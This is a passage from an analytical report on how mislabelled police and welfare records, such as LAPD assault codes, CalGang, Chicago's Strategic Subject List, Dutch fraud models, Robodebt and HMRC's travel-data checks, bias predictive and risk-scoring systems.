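Fixing the records creates another problem, because better recording can look like more crime. After the first newspaper investigation, the department retrained its staff and added a field for the FBI category to its crime report form. By early 2015 the undercount had fallen from 36% to 18% of the recorded total. With no change in actual violence, that improvement would raise recorded aggravated assaults by about 15% (1.36 divided by 1.18). A model trained on both periods would treat this as a rise in violence unless its developers knew about the change. The corrections were also incomplete. The department's own audit led to an estimate that serious assaults in 2014 were 23% higher than first reported, according to the Los Angeles Times's *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds*.

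### Gang databases

Gang database entries are harder to check than records of a traffic stop or an assault, because they record a judgement about a person, often without any crime to check it against. Police add people for admitting membership, wearing certain tattoos or clothes, spending time in certain places, or associating with people already in the database. Officers can easily add a name during ordinary patrols, and no court reviews the entry.

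In 2016, California's state auditor examined CalGang, a database shared by police across the state that listed more than 150,000 people. Agencies normally needed to show that someone met at least two criteria for gang membership before adding them, and had to remove the entry after five years if they had added nothing new. The auditor checked 100 people added by four agencies and found that 13 should not have been in the database. Of the 563 criteria entered for the 100 people, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. Elsewhere in the database, the auditor found 42 people who, according to their records, were less than a year old when police added them. Police had added 28 of them for admitting to being gang members. More than 600 entries had removal dates beyond the five-year limit.

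The infants were presumably typing errors, which a simple check on dates of birth would have caught. Unsupported criteria are harder to find because someone has to look for the original paperwork. If an officer enters one man without good evidence, that entry can also count against a cousin who is seen with him. A model that uses gang membership as an input would treat the cousin's entry as new information, and one that uses it as a label would learn which people police tend to notice together.

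In July 2020 prosecutors charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying the cards they used to record street interviews, some of which had allegedly led to false gang entries in the CalGang database. California's attorney general then stopped agencies from using any CalGang record that the Los Angeles police had created. He did not try to separate the accurate entries from the false ones, perhaps because nobody could do so using the database alone.

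### From tainted records to forecasts

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for places where bad police records might have affected crime forecasts. Evidence that a department kept bad records does not by itself show that they changed a forecast. Their term "dirty data" covers records that officers falsified as well as accurate records of biased or unlawful policing. In New York, for example, commanders under pressure to reduce serious crime persuaded some victims not to file complaints, while officers with quotas for arrests and summonses sometimes planted drugs on innocent people. A forecast based on those records could therefore underestimate serious crime and overestimate drug crime.

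The researchers identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing during a period covered by a government investigation, court ruling or settlement over police misconduct. In nine of them, records from that period were available to train or run the system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive. They then described three of the nine in detail:

| Jurisdiction | Misconduct | Link to forecasting |
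|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Unlawful stops that fell disproportionately on Black residents | Strong evidence that the system used tainted records |
| New Orleans | Extensive unlawful practices, which led to federal oversight | Very likely, but secrecy hid the extent |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Racial profiling of Latino residents by the sheriff's office | A high risk for any system there, and for neighbouring police who share its data |

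The misconduct is well documented, as is its overlap in time with the forecasting software, but its effect on particular forecasts is inferred. Richardson and colleagues ran no forecasts themselves, and they acknowledge that secrecy often prevented them from drawing "a straight line" between the bad records and the software. In Los Angeles, for example, the department was already working with PredPol when the newspaper reported the 14,000 misfiled assaults, but there is no evidence that those records went into the software. In the published trial there, PredPol forecast burglary and car crime, so the misfiled assaults would not have affected its forecasts.

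PredPol's developers suggest leaving out drug arrests, but Richardson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because misconduct that corrupts one category of records probably affects others. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the developers, argued that researchers should try to detect and correct the biases in police data instead of rejecting it outright. The Los Angeles audits partly support him, since outsiders found the errors and estimated their size. But they could do this only because officers had written down what happened. If officers plant drugs and their report is the only record, nobody can use it to work out what happened.

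A direct test would be to run the same forecasting system on the suspect records and on corrected ones, then compare where it sent the police. That requires access to both the software and the data, which departments and vendors rarely gave outsiders.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago comes closest to showing what such access could reveal. In 2013 its police began using the Strategic Subject List, a ranking of people thought likely to shoot someone or be shot. The first version listed 426 people according to their links with homicide victims. Two people were linked if police had arrested them together, or had arrested each of them with the same third person. Later versions gave people a score of up to 500. The data that the city published in 2017 covered almost 400,000 people and eight inputs:

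- age at the latest arrest
- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violence
- arrests for drugs
- arrests for weapons offences
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's recent criminal activity was rising or falling

When Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur reconstructed the formula for the New York Times in 2017, they found that gang affiliation made almost no difference to the score, while age mattered most. Bad records are therefore more likely to have affected scores through arrests than through gang affiliation. An unlawful stop that ended in a drug arrest could raise someone's score, even if a court later threw out the case. Nobody has recalculated the scores without arrests from unlawful stops, so the size of that effect is unknown.

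Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the first version in 2016. People on the list were no more or less likely than similar people not on it to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that police had used the list to find suspects after a shooting. Such arrests would then add to the records used for the next scores, as in the feedback loops described earlier. Only three of the 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list.

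The police said later versions were better, and the evaluation cannot rule that out. The department stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later, Chicago's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and said they could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

### The European ban on individual crime prediction

The European Union's AI Act has banned some systems of this kind since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's character. It exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

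The Act does not define an objective and verifiable fact, and a police record does not become one just because it is official. The assault on Hunter's wife would meet the test, since her injuries and the court case confirm it, even though the code in the database was wrong. A Connecticut traffic ticket with no court record would fail until someone explained the mismatch. An arrest proves that police arrested someone, but an investigator would still need the evidence behind it to link that person to a crime. Most gang entries would fail for two reasons. They often lack support, and wearing certain clothes or knowing certain people is not a criminal activity.

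But the word "solely" leaves a lot of room for argument. A police force could argue that a score like Chicago's rests partly on facts, such as previous arrests for violence, and so falls outside the ban. A critic could answer that adding up someone's past arrests to predict future crimes is profiling. If the police force won, its system would normally count as high-risk under the Act, which brings duties to check the quality of its data. Forecasts about places, like PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals.

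## Benefit fraud scores in the Netherlands

Dutch benefit authorities often recorded deliberate lies and honest mistakes under the same heading, then used those records to train models that selected people to investigate. Outsiders have been able to study three of these models: the national tax authority's model for childcare benefits, Rotterdam's model for welfare recipients, and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which its designers wanted to be fair and open from the start.

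### The childcare benefits model

The Dutch government covers part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so some parents have to repay money. In 2013 it began scoring applications and renewals with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked, drawing largely on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

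Developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct with others they had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points, and an application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who did not learn the reason for the score. The parents' payments stopped in the meantime. Part of the model adjusted itself to new cases without anyone reprogramming it.

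The label was therefore "incorrect application", and the tax authority described the model as a check for inaccuracy. The official who then reviewed the application could mark a parent as a fraudster, however small the error was.

The model used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch treats people differently by nationality, even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike.

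As with drug arrests, the past records depended on where officials had looked. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. A model trained on such records could learn to use nationality to predict mistakes even if foreign citizens made no more of them than anyone else.

### From a missing signature to gross negligence

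Parents had to pay the rest of the childcare bill themselves. If they paid late or paid too little, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the tax authority could claim back everything they had received, not only the part in dispute. Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters also got the mark "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if they owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, without anyone checking what they had intended. They could then no longer repay in instalments.

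Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €8,000 a year, and each pays €80 too little towards it. The poorer family has received 96% of the bill in benefit, or €7,680, and the richer family a third, or about €2,670. The authority reclaims all the benefit from both, and an official marks both as fraudsters. Only the poorer family owes more than €3,000, so only that family is recorded as having acted with intent or gross negligence. A model trained with that record as its label would learn to predict that poor families are more dishonest, even though these two families differed only in how much help they received. There is no evidence that these records went into the risk model.

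It is also not quite certain how often officials applied the €3,000 rule. Amnesty, citing the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, treats it as standard practice, adopted to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly. When state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen released the 2016 memo recommending the rule, she said it was unclear whether staff had followed it.

The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019, and many of them lost their savings, jobs or homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The accusations began eight years before the model came into use, and much of the harm had causes other than the model, although people often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm.

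The repayment rules caused much of the harm. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years and decided only in October 2019 that the authority could consider whether demanding it was proportionate. Parents would have faced those rules even if the model had identified incorrect applications perfectly.

Officials did some of the harm without any model. An anti-fraud team set up in 2013 targeted whole childcare agencies, assuming that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were cheating. In Eindhoven, visits to sixteen childminders produced no evidence of fraud, but officials still classed 317 clients of their agency as fraudsters, nearly all of whom had dual nationality. The authority referred only about 200 of the people labelled as fraudsters in this team's cases to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements. According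 to Amnesty, the authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to favour large repayment claims over accurate ones.

The model's contribution was therefore to select whose payments to stop first, and it selected foreign citizens too often. After the inquiry, the cabinet admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated. It is unknown how many of the 26,000 came to officials' attention through the model, and Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to it.

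### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones each year. Some only had to show bank statements, while investigators went into the homes of others and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits over small errors, and others had to repay large sums.

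Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked dozens of cities for their fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed one over. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED published the results in March 2023, and *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the technical work. The city refused to release its training data but sent charts of each variable, and the reporters found the rows of training data, without names, in the code behind the charts. The rows did not include the labels.

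Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and outputs a number. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model had 500 trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language, the length of the person's last relationship, and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It was trained on about 12,700 past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

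The label "yes fraud" covered any kind of illegality. The city told the reporters that welfare recipients must by law report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to discover unreported changes quickly. A man who hid a job and a woman who didn't realise she had to report a new flatmate would get the same label. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found some illegality in about 21% of cases. National auditors' offices in Europe have put welfare fraud at 0.2 to 0.4% of spending, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of money, but the gap suggests that most of the 21% involved small sums or honest mistakes.

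Braun and colleagues tested how passing the compulsory Dutch language requirement affected a claimant's fraud score. They made copies of the whole training file, changed everyone's answer on this point, and scored each copy. Claimants who had not passed were more than 1.5 times as likely to score in the top tenth, the group the city investigated, as claimants with otherwise identical files who had passed about two years earlier. When the researchers changed all the variables about proficiency in Dutch together, the ratio rose to 2.22.

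The merged label could explain this even if both groups are equally honest. Suppose 2% of claimants cheat deliberately, regardless of how good their Dutch is. Another 30% of those with poor Dutch make an honest mistake, perhaps because they misread a letter, compared with 12% of those who are fluent. The label is then positive for 32% of claimants with poor Dutch and 14% of fluent claimants, so a well-fitted model will score the first group more than twice as high on average. For each cheat it finds in that group, investigators will also question 15 people who made an honest mistake.

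The way the city had chosen past cases could produce the same pattern. Some investigations followed anonymous tips, some targeted a theme, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and some came from random draws or from the model itself. Braun and colleagues note that this mixture can skew a model even if nobody intends to discriminate. Suppose tips uncover an irregularity half the time and themed investigations a quarter of the time, for men and women alike. If 80% of the women in the file came in through tips and 80% of the men through themed investigations, with the rest of each group coming through the other route, the file will show irregularities for 45% of the women and 30% of the men. The city could have used the random cases as a fair test, but it mixed them in with the others.

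Age was the most important input by far. Braun and colleagues could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559 by lowering people's ages and changing nothing else. Yet the training file contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative file would have had about 880. Even if those 52 had been drawn at random from a group with a true rate of 21%, chance alone could have put their rate between about 10% and 32%.

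Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 irregularities instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have been investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance curve for the reporters, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh for a 50% improvement, but the improvement was in finding irregularities of any kind, and nobody has shown that the model found more deliberate fraud.

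### What Rotterdam's critics wanted instead

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had raised some of these problems two years before the journalists did. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results. The report also found that claimants could not see what part the model had played in their selection, and that the city did not check whether its algorithms did better than older methods.

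Four days after the audit appeared, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked councillors to stop profiling claimants until the city knew whether it could do so lawfully. They wanted staff to help people with their paperwork instead. Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021 after changing its set of variables four times without removing the bias. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) dates the model's permanent end to 2023 and argues that anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare could have seen the bias in its categories before the city used it.

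A committee convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit argued that cities could profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided they also drew some cases at random and could explain each selection (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). The committee considered Rotterdam's method too complex to explain. It accepted inputs such as age and missed appointments but rejected postcode, gender, low literacy and visits to a psychologist.

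Most usefully, the committee was willing to allow more profiling if the city used re-examinations to help people correct their claims. Officially, a re-examination of someone's welfare is not a fraud investigation, which requires concrete evidence and a separate procedure. Predicting who will make a mistake is quite a sensible way to decide whom to help with a form, but it becomes harmful when an investigator treats the prediction as grounds for suspicion. The committee's list of inputs is less reassuring, because the committee did not examine the quality of the data. Age may be acceptable in principle, but this model's training data included only 52 people under 27.

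### Smart Check

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, assessed people who were applying for welfare, not those already receiving it. Employees had always sent some applications to an investigator, and Smart Check was meant to improve how those applications were chosen. In Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national list of government algorithms, the city argued that the model would treat groups more equally than employees did, more reliably find the applications that needed investigating, and spare other applicants an unnecessary investigation. One employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

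Amsterdam's design avoided several of Rotterdam's faults. The model had 15 inputs, drawn from records of addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and none of them was the applicant's gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. The city also gave reporters the code and ran their tests on data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

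But the label still came from past investigations. It was "investigation-worthy", which is more accurate than "fraud" but records an employee's opinion, and the city admitted that employees interpreted the term subjectively. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas employees had flagged only about 7% of people.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. These are the results for the original model, by citizenship:

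| | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged foreign citizens on the first three measures and Dutch citizens on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

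No imperfect model could have equalised them all. Let p be the share of a group that the labels call investigation-worthy, c the share of those cases that the model catches, and d the share of its flags that are wrong. Correct flags make up cp of the group, so wrong ones make up cp · d/(1 − d). Dividing by the people who needed no investigation gives their chance of a wrong flag:

c · p/(1 − p) · d/(1 − d).

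The figures in the table imply that p was about 60% for foreign citizens and 47% for Dutch ones. Even if c and d had been the same for both groups, a foreign citizen who needed no investigation would have been about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch citizen who needed none. A more accurate model can reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But the measures cannot all be equal for both groups while p differs, and p depends on the opinions of the employees who supplied the labels.

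The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose the file has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and employees labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case, both groups have 50 labelled cases. The remaining Western applicants count as five-sixths of a case each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, so nationality alone no longer predicts the label. On the earlier applications, people with non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationality, and reweighting nearly eliminated this difference. However, the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

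### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 Amsterdam let the reweighted model screen all incoming applications. The bias came back, but against different people:

| Stage | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Employees, before the model | Women; Dutch citizens |
| Original model | Foreign citizens, especially non-Western ones |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Little difference between Western and non-Western applicants |
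| Reweighted model, pilot | Women (22% more likely than men); Dutch citizens |

The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than employees at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason was its threshold of 0.56 for flagging an application. If about 7% of applications really deserved investigation, but half of the training cases did, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of only about 9%, because the odds of 0.56 to 0.44 have to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

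The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. In the pilot, the model's errors affected the same groups as the employees' errors had, possibly because employees decided in both cases what counted as an error. Suppose a model flags 100 foreign citizens, 60 of whom need investigating. A fair reviewer will record 40 wrong flags, but a reviewer who distrusts foreigners may approve 70 of the investigations and record only 30. The model would then seem to wrongly flag fewer foreigners than it does. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Amsterdam, and a change in the mix of applicants could also have reversed the result. The city also couldn't compare the pilot with employees' choices over the same months, because the model had replaced those choices.

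Before the project failed, Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Better safeguards might not have won recipients over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study in which a right of appeal slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions but did not overcome their basic objection to such decisions.

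The city announced in late November 2023 that it was ending the project. Political pressure was growing, and the model was neither fairer nor more effective than the city's staff. The decision was reasonable, and the city could make it only because it had measured the results. But the model's entry in the city's algorithm register, last changed in September 2025, still lists greater fairness and accuracy as advantages.

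### The SyRI judgment and the rules since

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague had already ruled against a different system, SyRI, which combined data from several public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it affected nor the court could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court did not forbid governments from using new technology to look for fraud, and Rotterdam kept using its own model for more than a year afterwards.

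Redress for the childcare scandal started slowly. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 each. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no specific redress for discrimination by the risk model. Amnesty also called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud, and on using self-learning algorithms in government decisions that have a major effect on people.

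The EU's AI Act is milder. It classes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets or keeps essential benefits as high-risk, which probably includes models like Smart Check. Its data quality rules would require developers to examine where their training cases came from and whether they represent the people the model will score. Developers should then notice if a file has only 52 young people in it. They are less certain to notice that a label combines fraud with honest mistakes, since every entry may be correct by the agency's definition.

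Dutch authorities still use algorithms. Rotterdam's audit office has examined the city's use of them again and was much less critical than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Amnesty International (2026) still contests risk profiling. In June it published legal and scientific arguments for people who want to challenge the practice, and its examples include Dutch social fraud detection.

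## Benefit debts and suspensions produced by data matching

Benefit agencies also look for overpayments by data matching, or comparing their own records with another agency's. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit claims with tax records, and a British scheme compared Child Benefit claims with airline data. Both used a fixed rule to flag people, unlike the Dutch systems, which were trained models. People who could not show that they had been wrongly flagged could end up with a debt or a cancelled claim on file. An agency can later train a model on these records, and a label such as "overpaid" does not show that the overpayment was only assumed at first.

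### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on what they earned in it. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid someone over a year. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the two sets of records and asked people to explain any difference, often for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt.

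Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$75. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$425 a fortnight and owes A$5,525, when she actually owes nothing.

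Suppose a man claims the same benefit from January to June, earns A$26,000 in those months, and reports none of it. He earned A$2,000 a fortnight, so he should have received no benefit and owes A$6,500. Averaging gives him a debt of A$5,525, the same as the honest claimant's. The two have the same annual income and the same reported earnings, so nobody could tell from their debts which one was honest. A model trained to predict such debts would learn to pick out people with irregular work.

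Averaging was also unlawful, because the law based entitlement on what people earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

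Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the commission revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

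Refunds put right the legal wrong, but they did not establish who had been overpaid. The government withdrew the debts because of how it had calculated them, so the man in the example would get his money back too. A developer who relabelled every cancelled debt as "correctly paid" would replace one set of errors with another, probably much smaller one.

### Airline data and Child Benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but HMRC may not hear from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. It therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for claimants who seemed to have left. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined the results in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

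Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before a flight, so the data show who planned to travel, including people who cancelled or missed the plane. Britain does not collect border records when people leave, and the records of people entering were not on the system the Home Office used for sharing data. The Home Office flagged claimants who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks, at first using only flight data. A family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry could therefore look as if it had emigrated, as could a family that booked a flight but never took it. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that press investigations had found bookings for flights that were never taken. Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because many fly home to Dublin and drive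 across the border.

HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. It treated a match as the start of an enquiry. But it suspended the family's payments on the day it opened the enquiry and gave the claimant a month to send evidence.

It first tried this in a pilot in 2024, using a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and began a larger rollout in August 2025. The results, as of April 2026, were:

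| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Recorded as ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed as eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a check of employment records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office wrote in a short statement of its findings that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost their payments without warning. Its full figures imply a total of about 14,000, because HMRC had also suspended payments to the 5,327 people whom the employment check later cleared.

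### Why the share of ineligible claimants fell

The best-known difference between the pilot and the rollout is the timing of the employment check. In the pilot, before opening an enquiry, experienced staff looked for signs of a continuing British job in Pay As You Earn, the system through which employers deduct income tax. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the rollout and thought the check was too difficult for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. Thousands of people with British jobs then lost their payments.

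That mistake explains many of the suspensions, but it can't by itself explain the fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38%. Both percentages count the people whom the check cleared, whether staff ran it early or late. When HMRC restored the check in October 2025, however, it used a simpler version that was more generous to claimants. Even if all of the roughly 2,300 people this version cleared beyond the pilot's rate were really living abroad, counting them as ineligible would raise the share only to about 48%. Among decided cases that the check did not clear, 61% were ineligible in the pilot, against 51% in the rollout.

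Even this split is a little uncertain. A Treasury minister told Parliament in January 2026 that HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by the employment check from those who had sent evidence (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The problems in Northern Ireland explain very little of the gap. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants eligible, but leaving out all the Northern Ireland cases would raise the overall ineligible share by only about one percentage point.

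HMRC attributes the gap to a change it made after the complaints began, when it let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. John-Paul Marks, its chief executive, told MPs this was a "very high-trust model" in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). The National Audit Office also thought it likely that the change had made eligibility easier to confirm. But the change could explain the whole gap only if about 3,800 of the 8,829 people cleared after an enquiry, more than two in five, would have failed the pilot's test. Some of the 8,829 had sent documents anyway.

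The search window for absences had also grown, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only afterwards. A longer window can catch someone who spent four months abroad in 2021 and has lived in Leeds ever since, or a family whose child was born after the trip, so it should lower the share of matched claimants who turn out to be ineligible. HMRC said it hadn't spotted the change because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same, which is odd, since five years should contain more long absences than one. Comparing the results for old and recent absences would show how much the window mattered, but the National Audit Office gives no such breakdown.

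The telephone, the window and the gentler employment check most likely all contributed to the gap, but the published figures do not show how much of it each explains.

### How much proof to ask for

If the telephone explanation is right, the pilot's higher figure is not necessarily the more accurate one. HMRC asked claimants in the pilot for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school or nursery, and medical records. Some people who live in Britain will fail to produce all that in a month, and some who live abroad will pass if they only have to say on the phone that they live in Britain.

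Suppose 100 claimants remain after the employment check, and 50 of them live abroad. The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce the 61% and 51% in the actual results:

| Proof required | Living abroad, recorded as ineligible | Living in Britain, recorded as ineligible | Total recorded as ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 49 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 61 |
| A phone call | 45 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 51 |

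The stricter test misses one person abroad and wrongly stops the benefit of 12 people in Britain, while the looser one misses five and wrongly stops six. The recorded rate is ten points lower with the looser test, although the claimants are the same. The same totals would appear if staff made no mistakes and 61 people in one group and 51 in another lived abroad.

A model trained on the first set of outcomes would partly learn to predict who struggles with paperwork, while one trained on the second would make fewer of those errors but treat more people living abroad as residents. If a developer pooled the two, any characteristic more common in the pilot than in the rollout could look like a sign of emigration. To find out which standard produces better labels, HMRC would need to audit a random sample of closed cases, using evidence that did not depend on the claimant's reply. It has been looking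 at border entry records and other data, but by June 2026 it had found no other source that reliably improved its assessments of residence.

### Silence as an answer

HMRC's procedure was to end the benefit of anyone who did not reply. At the hearing in January 2026 Marks described about 5,600 people who had not responded to letters or calls and were therefore "deemed to have left the country". The monthly figures that Marks (2026) later sent the committee show what happened to the open cases:

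| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

In January and February HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and recorded roughly nine in ten of them as ineligible. Its figures do not separate people who never replied from people whose evidence was insufficient, but the timing suggests that most of those found ineligible had never replied.

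Most of the people who did not reply may well have left Britain. A letter to a British address is less likely to reach someone who has moved to Portugal, and a family still in Britain will usually ring to ask why it has stopped receiving £27 a week for its first child. But others who did not reply will have moved house within Britain, been ill, or given up on the form. HMRC sent anyone flagged for a trip to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It had not tested the letter and believes that most of the claimants received it.

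People can ask HMRC to reconsider, and by July such requests had helped bring the ineligible total down from 9,600 to 9,300. This low rate of correction is weak evidence of how many of the remaining findings are right, because someone who didn't answer the first letter is unlikely to contest the second. American tax auditors face the same problem with taxpayers who don't answer their letters.

The label also doesn't show whether a claimant acted honestly. Tomlinson told Parliament in another answer that HMRC holds no breakdown of the types of error and fraud among people it found non-compliant. A parent who deliberately kept claiming from abroad, one who forgot to report a move, and one who never opened the letter may all have the same entry, much as deliberate fraud and honest mistakes did in Rotterdam.

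HMRC miscounted its own decisions. In January Marks told MPs that staff had confirmed 17,048 claimants as eligible by the end of December, but the corrected figure was 12,800. HMRC had included cases that it assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks took the revised figures as evidence that the scheme had worked better than earlier reports suggested. The revised figures include more findings of ineligibility, but they can't show whether those findings are correct.

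### HMRC's case and the changes in 2026

HMRC has a reasonable argument for using the travel data. It loses an estimated £270 million a year to error and fraud in Child Benefit, about 2% of what it pays out, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. Asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time would bother millions of people to find a few thousand ineligible claimants. In the pilot, HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 61% of enquiries, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It expected the scheme to save £14 for every £1 it cost. HMRC also says that its staff, not a computer, decided whether to suspend or end each claim.

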